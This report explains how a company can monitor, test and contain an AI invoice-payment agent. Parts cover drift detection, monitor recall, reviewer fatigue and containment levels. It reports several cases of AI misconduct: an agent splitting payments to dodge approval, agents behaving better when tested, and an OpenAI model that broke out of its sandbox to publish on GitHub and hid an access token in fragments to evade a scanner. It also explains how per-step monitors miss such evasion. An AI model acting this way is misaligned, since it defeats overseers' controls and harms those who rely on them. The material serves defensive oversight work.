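Synthetic tests can expose a scheme that doesn't work, but they are much weaker evidence that one will work in practice, because they can't show how often real agents fail, how fraudsters will adapt or whether a busy clerk will answer an alarm. They also tend to give monitors complete logs, which a real company may not have.

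### Planting bad runs in the live system

The company can answer some of these questions by planting bad runs in its normal workload. A planted run passes through the real logs, alarms and staff, so it can reveal a broken connection that a laboratory test would miss. OpenAI plans something similar, with tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

If the agent recognises a forged invoice and refuses to pay it, the invoice doesn't test the monitor. To test the monitor, the company could instruct a copy of the agent to skip the register check, and direct the copy's payments to an account the company owns. It should keep the copy's notes away from the real agent, which might otherwise learn a false bank account from them, and leave planted runs out of its failure statistics.

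If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted runs, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%, so the true miss rate could be from one in 25 to one in five. If it caught 450 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

The company should also record what happens after each alarm. If clerks stop only 36 of the 45 flagged payments, the scheme has stopped 36 of 50, or 72%, with an interval from about 58% to 83%. The nine flagged payments that went through are more like the alert of 27 June than a failure of detection, so a better monitor wouldn't fix the problem. A clearer instruction or a longer hold might.

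Clerks may be more alert during a trial than in ordinary work. They normally see one bad run every five days in a random sample of 200 runs a day. If the company plants two a day in that sample, bad runs become 11 times as common, and the clerks may start to look for them. Spreading the planted runs over several months would give a more realistic result but take longer.

Planted runs measure recall only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. If the monitor's designers also write the cases, they will probably leave out whatever they overlooked when they designed it. The company could ask clerks, outside testers and fraud investigators to write some of the cases, and keep the details from the designers until the trial is over.

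Planted runs can also show how much the layers overlap, but 50 are too few because the monitor misses only five of them. If reviewers catch three of those five, their recall on runs the monitor missed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The company would need around 500 planted runs to collect 50 misses.

It can save most of the clerks' time by running the monitor on those 500 cases offline, then adding only the 50 that the monitor misses to the records that clerks review. If the clerks catch 35 of the 50, their recall is 70%, the same as on other bad runs, and about 3% of bad runs would escape if they reviewed every run. If they catch only ten, about 8% would escape.

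## Finding and explaining drift between the layers

Over the next 15 days, the clerks read another 3,000 randomly chosen invoice runs and find 12 bad ones, up from three. The agent also uses its tools differently in live operation than it did in the tests. Either change could be drift, a lasting change after which one layer's evidence no longer matches another layer's or its own earlier evidence. The agent may have got worse, but the company may instead have started to receive harder invoices, or a stricter clerk may have joined. Looking for a fault in the agent would not help in either of the last two cases.

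Some gaps between layers exist from launch and aren't drift. If an agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, for example, its test and live results will differ from the first day. The company should therefore check whether a gap has grown since launch.

### Whether the failure rate has changed

The two samples are the same size, so if the failure rate had stayed the same, each of the 15 bad runs would be equally likely to fall in either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as three to 12, in either direction, is then

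2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

The four numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one, two or three runs out of 15. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split.

The new rate, 0.4%, is still below the 0.5% limit from the tests. An agent that fails 0.4% of the time would get through 600 tests without a failure about 9% of the time, so the test and live results don't clearly conflict. Yet the company now has about eight bad runs a day instead of two. If it raised an alarm only when the live failure rate exceeded the limit from the tests, it would miss this fourfold increase. The limit helps in deciding whether to release the agent, but the earlier live runs are a much better baseline for detecting a decline.

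#### Repeated checks

The 3.5% is less convincing if the company was watching many measures at once. Suppose it checks six every week, such as the failure rate, the length of runs and the share of external calls. That makes 24 checks in four weeks. If nothing has changed and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false signal at the 5% level is about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴), and the chance that at least one check reaches 3.5% or lower is about 58%.

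The result is decent evidence if the company named the failure rate in advance as its main measure, but hardly any if someone picked it out of the 24 afterwards. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 24, which gives a threshold of about 0.2% for each check. That keeps the overall chance of a false signal at 5% or less, but the rise from three to 12 would no longer meet the threshold.

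A sequential test is better suited to repeated checks. It keeps a running score that the company can inspect after every run. Suppose the test compares the old failure rate of 0.1% with a worse one of 0.4%. The score starts at 1. A bad run is four times as likely under the worse rate, so the test multiplies the score by 4. A good run is slightly less likely, so the test multiplies the score by 0.996/0.999, or about 0.997.

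If the true rate is 0.1%, the next run doesn't change the score on average, because 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × (0.996/0.999) = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. That gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, so the company can raise an alarm at a score of 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often it checks. If the true rate is 0.4%, the score takes about 1,200 reviewed runs on average to reach 20, which is six days of reading for the clerks.

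With 12 bad runs in 3,000, the score would be around 2,100. This looks far stronger than the 3.5% only because the test treats the old rate as exactly 0.1%, when that figure rests on three failures. The old rate could have been as high as 0.26%. If the company tested 0.26% against 0.52%, the same 12 failures would give a score of 1.7. Sequential tests allow frequent checks without raising the risk of false alarms, but they don't correct for a poorly measured baseline.

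They also react slowly after a long good period. A month at the old rate would typically bring the score down to about 0.00006, and a later rise to 0.4% would then take 25 days to reach the alarm instead of six. The company can restart the score at 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the 5% limit then no longer covers the agent's whole time in operation, so false alarms will occur from time to time.

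### Comparing how the agent uses its tools

Failures are rare, but the agent makes 80,000 tool calls a day, so a change in how it works may show up there first. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For each kind of call, the company multiplies the live share by the natural logarithm of the live share divided by the test share, then adds up the results:

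| Kind of call | Tests | Live runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 70% | 55% | 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.133 |
| Write | 20% | 25% | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.056 |
| External | 10% | 20% | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the direction of comparison, and measuring how far the tests depart from the live runs gives 0.055 instead.

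A value of 0.062 isn't inherently large or small, and statistical significance doesn't show which it is, because almost any change in the agent's work will be significant. If calls were independent, 50 of them, little more than one run, would make this difference significant, and a day's worth would do the same for a shift of 0.3 percentage points.

The divergence also doesn't measure harm. A typical 40-step run now includes eight external calls instead of four. The divergence would be 0.062 whether the extra calls looked up exchange rates or sent invoice data to an unknown address. It would be zero if the agent made the same mix of calls as before but paid a fraudster. The company can use the divergence to decide which runs to open, starting with the external calls, which contribute most to it, but it has to read those runs to find out whether anything is wrong.

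### Comparing the agent's reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj look for drift in an agent's written reasoning. Software converts the reasoning from each approved sample run into a list of numbers and averages the lists to form a baseline. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then computes the same average for the latest 100 live runs. The drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. The drift ratio is the drift divided by an alarm threshold, and a ratio above 1 triggers a human review.

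The threshold has to allow for the small number of live runs. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method repeatedly draws two random groups from the approved samples, one the size of the baseline and one the size of the live window, and records how far apart they are. A cruder method splits the baseline into equal halves, which gives two groups of 250 for their riskiest agents, which have 500 approved samples. Averages of 250 runs vary less than averages of the 100 runs in a live window, so this method set too strict a threshold and flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

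In the 17-agent simulation, the better threshold flagged all seven changed agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. The unchanged agents had ratios between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the changed ones between 3.3 and 8.3. But the simulation used random vectors in place of real reasoning, and the injected change was large. No agent had a ratio between 0.9 and 3.3, so the test provides no evidence about moderate drift. Zero false alarms among ten unchanged agents is also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26% per agent.

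Narayanan and Nagaraj accept false alarms in 1% of windows for agents in their middle tier, where the invoice agent belongs. If the company used blocks of 100 runs as windows and checked 20 a day, it would get one false alarm every five days on average, which seems manageable. A bigger problem is that the method compares averages, which will hardly move if one run in 100 starts to follow a fraudster's instructions.

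### Six possible causes

Once the company has decided that a change is probably real, it can look for the cause. Each of the six main possibilities has a check that tends to single it out:

| Cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A changed measuring process | Give the same records to the old and new reviewers or monitors | They score the same runs differently |
| A changed configuration | Compare a fingerprint of the running definition with that of the tested one | The fingerprints differ |
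| A different mix of tasks | Compare results within each kind of task | The change disappears |
| A model updated by its provider | Repeat a frozen set of tests with simulated tools and no memory | Results change although the definition hasn't |
| A changed environment | Rerun the same tasks with old and current tool responses | The agent fails only with the current ones |
| Accumulated memory | Rerun the same tasks with current notes, old notes and no notes | The agent fails only with the current notes |

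Several causes can act at once. If a new clerk joins the same week the provider updates the model, finding that one caused drift doesn't rule out the other.

#### A different mix of tasks

Suppose the company has just bought a foreign subsidiary, and its records show this:

| | Domestic invoices | Foreign invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Read, write and external calls | 73%, 19%, 8% | 43%, 29%, 28% |
| Share of runs in the tests and first live sample | 90% | 10% |
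| Share of runs in the second live sample | 40% | 60% |
| Bad runs in the first live sample | 1 of 2,700 | 2 of 300 |
| Bad runs in the second live sample | 1 of 1,200 | 11 of 1,800 |

The agent handles each kind of invoice with the same mix of tool calls as before, so the divergence within each kind is zero. Its failure rate on foreign invoices fell only slightly, from 0.67% to 0.61%. The growth in foreign work accounts for the whole change in tool use and nearly all of the extra failures.

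This is still a problem for the company, which has four times as many bad payments. The original tests also included only about 60 foreign invoices, and 60 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%. The agent hasn't changed, but the 0.5% limit applied to a different mix of work from the one it handles now.

Wang and colleagues designed MI9 to compare an agent's behavior automatically with a separate baseline for each of its goals. Each baseline records how often the agent uses each tool and in what order events occur. MI9 compares the old and new distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from the average of the two. For the invoice agent's overall tool use, it would be about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, by contrast, has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the agent uses a tool that never appeared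 in the tests. For measures such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because the test uses ranks, a few extremely slow runs can't dominate the result as they could with an average.

MI9 treats drift as a risk factor that may justify closer monitoring, rather than as a violation. If a trading agent keeps the goal of "portfolio optimization" but changes the size of its positions, MI9 raises an alert and limits those positions until a person has reviewed them. This is sensible because the drift signal doesn't show whether a change is harmful or an adaptation.

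However, the method depends on how finely the company defines goals. If every invoice run has the goal "pay this invoice", MI9 would report the growth in foreign work as drift. MI9's headline detection rate on synthetic scenarios covers the whole framework, so it doesn't measure how well this comparison works by itself.

#### A changed configuration

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that detects changes to an agent's definition. Quadri works for Veldt Labs, which makes the software. It writes the fields that affect the agent's policy, including its instructions, model, tools, access level and permission to delegate, in a standard form and calculates a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint changes if even one character of the definition changes, and otherwise stays the same. The software leaves out counters and timestamps because they would change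 the fingerprint constantly.

When the fingerprint changes, KYA identifies the altered fields and flags them for human review. It also stores each version with the reported time of the change and the time the record arrived. A large gap between the two may reveal a backdated edit.

A fingerprint covers only the fields that go into it. Quadri says there are 18, although the published list has 19 names. None of them is an obvious place for a spending limit, the agent's memory or the version of the surrounding software. If the company raised the invoice agent's €5,000 limit in the payment tool, the fingerprint might stay the same, so the company should add fields for these settings itself. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that nobody has changed the instructions, but weaker evidence that the whole configuration is the same.

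KYA also compares declared human involvement with actual involvement. Each run's record includes the mode that the definition specifies and the mode that the agent used. In Quadri's example, the definition specifies a mixture of human and autonomous work, but the agent runs autonomously 90% of the time. The fingerprint still matches because nobody has edited the definition, yet people supervise the agent much less than the company's risk assessment assumed. The comparison can't show whether the people involved paid attention; checking that requires the approval times.

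Quadri names three kinds of drift that leave the fingerprint unchanged: changes in how a provider's model behaves, in the data a tool returns, and in the documents the agent searches. So the company has to run the agent to find them.

#### An updated model or a changed environment

The company can check for a model update by running the agent every month on a frozen set of invoices, with simulated tools and an empty memory. If the results change while the definition stays the same, the most likely cause is a change in the provider's model. If the provider still offers the older version, the company can run both and compare the results.

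The frozen set should consist mostly of hard cases, because they can reveal a change in the model with about a tenth as many runs as ordinary cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.4%, the company would need about 4,300 ordinary runs at each date. For invoices that the agent gets right half the time, about 400 runs at each date would be enough to detect a drop to 40%. Hard cases don't show how often the agent fails in normal work, however.

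The environment can change while the agent stays the same. For instance, the supplier register might start returning inactive accounts along with active ones. To check for this, the company can rerun the failed invoices with tool responses saved before the change, then with current ones. If the agent fails only with the current responses, the company should look at the tools.

Before changing anything, the company should rerun each failed invoice several times. An invoice that failed once may succeed on the next nine attempts. If the company switched to the old tool responses first, it would credit them with an improvement that was due to chance.

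#### Accumulated memory

An agent that keeps notes can change even if its model, tools and tasks don't. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show why a rising failure count isn't enough to prove that it has changed. They ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron. Violations piled up whether or not the agent had memory, as the messages became more numerous and more sensitive.

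To separate the two effects, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They ran the same 40 test requests on each copy without letting the agent store anything new, then ran them again without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent gave an unsafe answer with memory and a safe one without it, and the unsafe content was traceable to something stored.

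In one example, an agent summarized emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and stored the summary as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Neither email contained that figure, and no attacker was involved.

The researchers tested eight memory designs, and in most of them the violation rate rose as the memory grew. Designs that search widely through old material reached roughly 30% to 50% on two synthetic workloads, while one that favours recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling past interactions reduced the effect for some designs but didn't remove the upward trend, so the main cause seems to be what the agent has stored rather than its order.

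These rates are far higher than a company should expect in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that had already produced a violation in a pilot. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. In a second experiment, coding agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as their memory filled with routine notes. This happened in all seven combinations of model and software, but each was tested on only 20 tasks, so the highest rate for GPT-5.4, 30%, represents only six tasks.

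The invoice company can copy this method. It should save the agent's notes at launch and every month afterwards, then rerun the failed invoices with the current notes, with the launch notes and with no notes. This is especially important for the invoice agent because its original tests began with an empty memory.

#### A changed measuring process

Reviewers have different standards, so replacing one can look like a change in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper by Zhang and Esposito from October 2026, measured this effect for an agent that conducts live job interviews. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, and two of them did nearly all the scoring.

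The first reviewer scored part of every batch. The second joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on an overall quality index. The agent seemed not to improve in the raw averages. After adjusting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also rose.

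Correcting every score by a fixed amount would not have worked, because the gap between the reviewers depended on what they were judging. The second reviewer was much stricter than the first about delays in conversation, about as strict on whether the video froze, and flagged critical failures less often (2.0% against 5.0%). Reviewers seem to differ most when judging matters of degree.

Reviewers who use the same form can also miss the same problems. When the firm tested a pre-release version of the agent, the reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the detailed checklist scores barely changed. An open question at the end of a form can therefore reveal a decline that the checklist misses.

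The invoice clerks could test whether a new colleague explains the rise from three to 12 by having that colleague reread 1,000 runs from the earlier period. If the new clerk finds about four bad runs, which matches the new rate, the standard for a bad run has probably changed. If the new clerk finds none, the increase is probably real. Having two clerks read the same few hundred random runs wouldn't help much, because those runs would probably contain no failures.

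A new version of the model behind a monitor is effectively a new reviewer, and so is a new version of the program that converts reasoning into numbers. The company should keep some old records and score them with both the old and new versions before it switches.

### How quickly old evidence loses its value

The interviewing agent also changed when its developers had released nothing. Zhang and Esposito compared the adjusted scores with a log of three production releases and found that most of the movement in the index occurred between releases. The largest single step came in late May, seven weeks after the last release. They suggest that the cause could be an unlogged change, an unannounced update by the model's provider, or a different mix of interviews, but their data can't distinguish between these.

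They use this movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays informative. If quality moves randomly, the uncertainty about its current level after h weeks without an evaluation is

√(P + q × h)

where P is the uncertainty left by the last evaluation, expressed as a variance, and q is the variance that each week adds. For the interviewing agent, q was about 0.0074. After roughly five weeks, the uncertainty was as large as the effect of the biggest release, so the firm could no longer have told whether a change of that size had happened.

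Five weeks is not a rule for other agents, because the plausible range is one to 21 weeks and most of the movement came from one step rather than steady change. But the invoice agent's tests are now about three months old, and the company has no measurement of its own showing that they are still informative.

Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) gives often-repeated figures for how agents deteriorate over long use. These figures come from simulation, not from agents doing real work. They can illustrate how drift might develop, but the company shouldn't use them to set its testing schedule or treat them as a normal rate of decline.

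Agreement with a separate measure is more reassuring. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports Zhang and Esposito's finding that the agent improved. The drop doesn't show that the evaluations caused the improvement, since the firm had no comparable agent that wasn't evaluated.

### Deciding which layer to believe

When the layers disagree, the company can work through the causes in this order, which puts the cheapest checks first where possible:

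1. Rescore a sample of old runs with the current reviewers and monitors. If the old runs now look as bad as the new ones, the agent probably hasn't changed, and the company was underestimating its failures before.
2. Compare the fingerprint of the running definition with that of the tested one. If they differ, rely on the live runs until someone has tested the new definition.
3. Compare results within each kind of task. If the change disappears, believe the live runs about the current workload, and the tests only about the kinds of task they covered well.
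4. Rerun the failed tasks unchanged, then with one difference at a time: old tool responses, old notes and, if it is still available, the old model.
5. If the cause is still unknown, go by whichever layer gives the worse result.

The fifth step will sometimes be too cautious. But an unexplained gap means the company doesn't understand at least one of its measurements, and it can't tell which until it finds the cause.

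As long as the configuration hasn't changed, the company should still rely mainly on random reviews of live runs for common failures and on the forged test invoices for fraud. A confirmed fraud in live work overrides the results of those tests, even if they were clean.

Apparent improvements also need checking. If alarms fall by half while the frozen tests show no improvement, the monitor may have become worse at detecting problems. Planted bad runs can show whether its recall has changed.

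#### When to reset the baseline

After a legitimate change, the old baseline will keep triggering alarms about behaviour that the company has accepted. Resetting it stops the alarms but can hide a decline. If the company resets the baseline four times and accepts a 50% rise in failures each time, the failure rate goes from 0.1% to about 0.5%, although no single increase looked alarming.

A baseline that updates itself can also miss gradual drift. MI9's thresholds adjust to how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past. If the invoice agent's tool use had moved from the test pattern to the live one in equal steps over 20 weeks, the divergence in the first week would have been only about 0.0002. Comparing each week with the one before would probably never have raised an alarm, so the company should also keep a fixed baseline.

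Wang and colleagues do limit this by having MI9 adopt a new baseline after a change of goal only if the agent's behaviour fits its declared goal. MI9 also keeps watching for manipulation of the goal itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter about new model versions. Their approach suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, and lets the agent return only after it has passed its tests again and supplied new samples. That prevents comparisons between incompatible models, but the new samples alone can't show whether the new model is worse than the old one. The company should run both models on the same frozen tests before it discards anything.

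For the invoice agent, a reset should meet four conditions:

- A check has identified the cause. A wish for fewer alarms is not a cause.
- The new behaviour meets the original limits on failures, including for any kind of task that has become more common.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from a quieter monitor has approved the reset and recorded the reason.
- The company keeps the old baseline and continues to report the total change since launch.

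The growth in foreign invoices meets the first condition but not yet the second, because 60 test invoices are too few. If the agent processed about 600 foreign invoices without a mistake, the company could show that its failure rate on them is below 0.5%. The agent would probably fail that test if it kept failing at the live sample's rate of 0.61%, which would give it only about a 3% chance of processing all 600 correctly. The company could then adopt a new baseline for tool use, where the change is harmless, and keep the old one for failures.

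## Acting when an agent's tier changes

Suppose a clerk confirms that the invoice agent split a €9,000 payment to avoid a manager's approval. The agent moves to tier 4, and the company has to decide what it may still do. There are roughly five responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | For the invoice agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | The company stores every note the agent reads or writes | It prevents nothing |
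| Human approval for some actions | A manager approves payments to new bank accounts | Clerks' time and late payments |
| Fewer permissions | The agent drafts payments but can't send them | Someone else has to send them |
| A paused run | The agent waits before step 38 until a clerk answers | One late invoice, if it pauses at a safe point |
| Withdrawal | The agent gets no more invoices | Clerks have to process 2,000 invoices a day |

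The order is approximate because a pause affects one run, while reducing permissions affects all of them. After a confirmed split, the company should pause the run and remove the payment tool until it knows the cause. Closer logging is enough for a vague suspicion but not for harm in progress. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

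### MI9's four levels of containment

Wang and colleagues give MI9 a similar ladder:

1. **State-preserving monitoring.** The agent keeps working while MI9 collects more data and asks a person to check high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses certain kinds of tools or gets read-only versions.
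4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

MI9 terminates an agent only after these levels have failed to contain a critical violation. It restricts agents in higher tiers more severely for the same violation.

The second level would suit a research agent that works for days. It is little help with the invoice agent, because letting that agent finish its current task means letting it pay the invoice. Isolation is more useful because clerks can see whether the agent keeps splitting payments. But the agent might recognise the simulated bank and behave better, and its notes would record payments that never happened. The company should delete those notes before the agent returns to real work.

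Wang and colleagues leave the choice of level largely to each organisation. Their formula selects the most probable level given the agent's tier, the context and the organisation's policy, but they don't explain how to estimate the probabilities. Their example for an investment bank is easier to use. A trading agent in the top tier is monitored more closely if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricted if it trades an unauthorised instrument, and isolated if a position exceeds 150% of its limit. The invoice company could write similar triggers for split payments and unregistered accounts.

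#### When stopping does more harm than finishing

Wang and colleagues warn that stopping a trading agent partway through can leave a bank unhedged, because the agent may have made one trade but not the second, meant to cancel the first one's risk.

The invoice agent has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it pays an invoice at step 38 and records the payment in the ledger at step 39. If the company stops the agent between those steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a later run may pay it again. Stopping at step 30 would avoid this. The company should mark safe stopping points and, once a payment has gone out, make sure that the ledger entry follows. If the company no longer trusts the agent, ordinary software can write the entry from the bank's record.

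MI9's tests measured how often the system detected and blocked violations, but not how often an intervention did harm by leaving work half done.

### Quarantine and dependent agents

Under the scheme Narayanan and Nagaraj propose for banks, there is reason to quarantine an agent when another agent that supplies it fails, but not merely because the agent's tier is high.

The scheme represents a bank's agents as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails, the scheme blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. When the trade execution agent fails in the 17-agent simulation, the scheme blocks six others. The remaining ten keep working, including three in the top tier.

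A separate score measures how badly each blocked agent is affected. It adds 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. The score isn't used to decide which agents to block, because three blocked agents upstream would then count as much as one failed agent.

The simulation can't show that this rule is good, because the rule blocks those six agents by design. Blocking two of them also looks like a mistake. One monitors position limits and the other raises an alert when trading breaches a limit, so a failure in the trading agent disables two controls on trading. Wang and colleagues warn against blocking agents that oversee risk. It would be better to keep those two running on data from another source, such as the exchange's own records.

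The graph also contains only the dependencies that someone has declared. If the invoice agent and a purchasing agent share a file of supplier notes that nobody listed, a false note can pass between them without triggering a block. Passing a new test doesn't correct earlier work either. A cash forecasting agent could pass all its tests and still have a month of duplicate payments in its data.

Restrictions on an agent also have to cover the subagents it delegates work to. If the invoice agent loses its payment tool but a subagent keeps one, the restriction achieves little. MI9 can therefore remove permissions from subagents along with their parent.

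When Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor gives a milder warning and sends an agent for human review, the agents downstream keep working. Reviewers have two days to decide on the riskiest agents, five for the middle tier and 14 for the lowest. The invoice agent would complete 10,000 runs in five days, so the company should hold the agent's riskier payments during the review.

### Reviewer hours and alert fatigue

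The monitor that checks every step of the invoice agent's runs raises 78 false alarms a day and 1.8 real ones. The clerks' workload depends on how long each alarm takes to investigate:

| Minutes per alarm | Hours a day | Hours per bad run caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 26.6 | 14.8 |

At ten minutes each, false alarms take up 13 of the 13.3 hours. Two clerks who each spend six hours a day on alarms would fall about eight alarms further behind every day. After two working weeks, a new alarm would wait more than a day for review, and the supplier's payment would be delayed by as long.

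The company could instead take the time from random reviews. If checking an alarm takes as long as reading a run, 80 alarms a day would use up 40% of the clerks' 200 daily reviews. With the remaining 120, the clerks would need 25 days instead of 15 to have a 95% chance of reading at least one bad run, at a failure rate of 0.1%. Checking only the payment call takes much less time, about 38 minutes a day.

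Tier 4 is far more expensive than either. If a person needs five minutes to approve a payment properly, approving 2,000 a day takes 167 hours, the work of about 28 clerks. The company probably can't sustain that for long, so it would have to take away the payment tool or give the agent fewer invoices.

These figures hold only if the clerks stay attentive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of them experience burnout. This doesn't establish that the alerts caused the burnout, or how many real attacks the analysts missed. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is more direct evidence, since testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

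Accuracy is also a poor way to check whether clerks are paying attention, because a clerk who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 98% of the time. Planted bad runs are a better check. Srikumar and Nguyen add that reviewers need knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts, so the company can't easily solve the problem by hiring temporary staff.

### A full cycle at OpenAI

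OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restricted one model and later returned it to limited use. The model was built to work autonomously for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

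In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public site GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but that did not reverse its effects, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

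In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It explained the purpose of these steps to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor that read the whole run would have had plenty of warning, but one that judged each step separately might have found nothing wrong.

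OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new adversarial tests from the observed failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, which OpenAI says kept it aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

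When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished. For payments, someone other than the person waiting for the invoice to go through should decide whether the model continues.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and a replay in which the model behaves well can't be used to measure the monitor's recall.

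The severity ratings are also questionable. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, partly through luck. If the company rated the invoice agent's failed attempts the same way, a fraudulent payment would look minor if the bank happened to refuse it.

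OpenAI then restored limited internal access, starting with cautious settings that it has since adjusted to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but neither this report nor the clean record OpenAI published in March covers the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Turning an incident into a test

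OpenAI says that doing better on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. The invoice company could turn the split payment into a test in four steps:

1. Save the invoice, the tool responses, the agent's notes and the exact configuration.
2. Replay the run many times on the unrepaired agent, with a simulated bank, and count how often it splits the payment.
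3. Write variants with other suppliers, other amounts and three-way splits, and keep some of them from the people making the repair.
4. Run the repaired agent on the original and the variants, then add them all to the regular test set.

The second step determines how strongly a clean result supports the repair. If the unrepaired agent splits the payment in 30% of replays, an agent with a useless repair would get through ten replays without a split only about 3% of the time. If the unrepaired agent splits it in 5% of replays, the company needs 59 clean replays for similar confidence. If it never splits it, the replay is missing something, and a clean result after the repair means very little.

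#### Changes that require new tests

An incident isn't the only reason to test again. For the invoice agent, the main triggers might be these:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | The full test set, including past incidents |
| New tool or higher spending limit | The starting tier, then the full test set |
| New kind of invoice | Enough tests of that kind to support its own limit |
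| Repair after a serious incident | The incident test, its variants and the full test set |
| New version of a monitor | Old records and planted bad runs |

Narayanan and Nagaraj treat an edit to an agent's standing instructions as a new model. If the running instructions don't match the registered ones, the agent stops until someone reviews the change. They require agents in their two riskier tiers to be retested after a model update, without exception.

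Their software checks the provider's model version hourly for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. With a daily check, the invoice agent could complete up to 2,000 runs on a new model before anyone noticed. Where the provider supplies the model name, each run's log would show the change sooner.

### Why restoring autonomy takes more evidence

Suppose that approving every payment by hand costs €5,000 a day, and that an agent with the payment-splitting fault would lose €50,000 a day without approval. If p is the probability that the agent has the fault, approval is worth its cost when

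p × 50,000 > 5,000

or when p is above 10%. In this simple calculation, the same threshold applies to removing autonomy and restoring it. Restoring it is harder because the evidence accumulates much more slowly.

One alarm from a monitor with 50% precision can raise p, the probability that the agent is faulty, to 50% within seconds. Clean runs lower it only gradually. If a faulty agent misbehaves in a share q of its runs, each clean run multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − q. Lowering p from 50% to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) therefore takes about 2.2/q clean runs. If a faulty agent splits one payment in 1,000, that is 2,200 runs, or about a day. If it splits one in 100,000, the company needs 220,000 runs, or 110 days. The company also needs a way to check that each run was clean.

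A test that reproduces the incident is much faster. If the unrepaired agent misbehaves in 30% of replays, seven clean replays provide as much evidence as those 220,000 ordinary runs, provided the repair also works on other invoices.

The company should also leave a gap between the two thresholds. If it required approval at 10% and lifted the requirement at 9.9%, a few ordinary runs could switch the requirement on and off repeatedly. Waiting until p falls to, say, 2% would avoid most of this and leave some room for error in the estimate.

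### Legal duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk AI systems mainly responsible for monitoring them and reporting incidents. A provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses it.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and review experience from real use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*. They must base this work on a written plan. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

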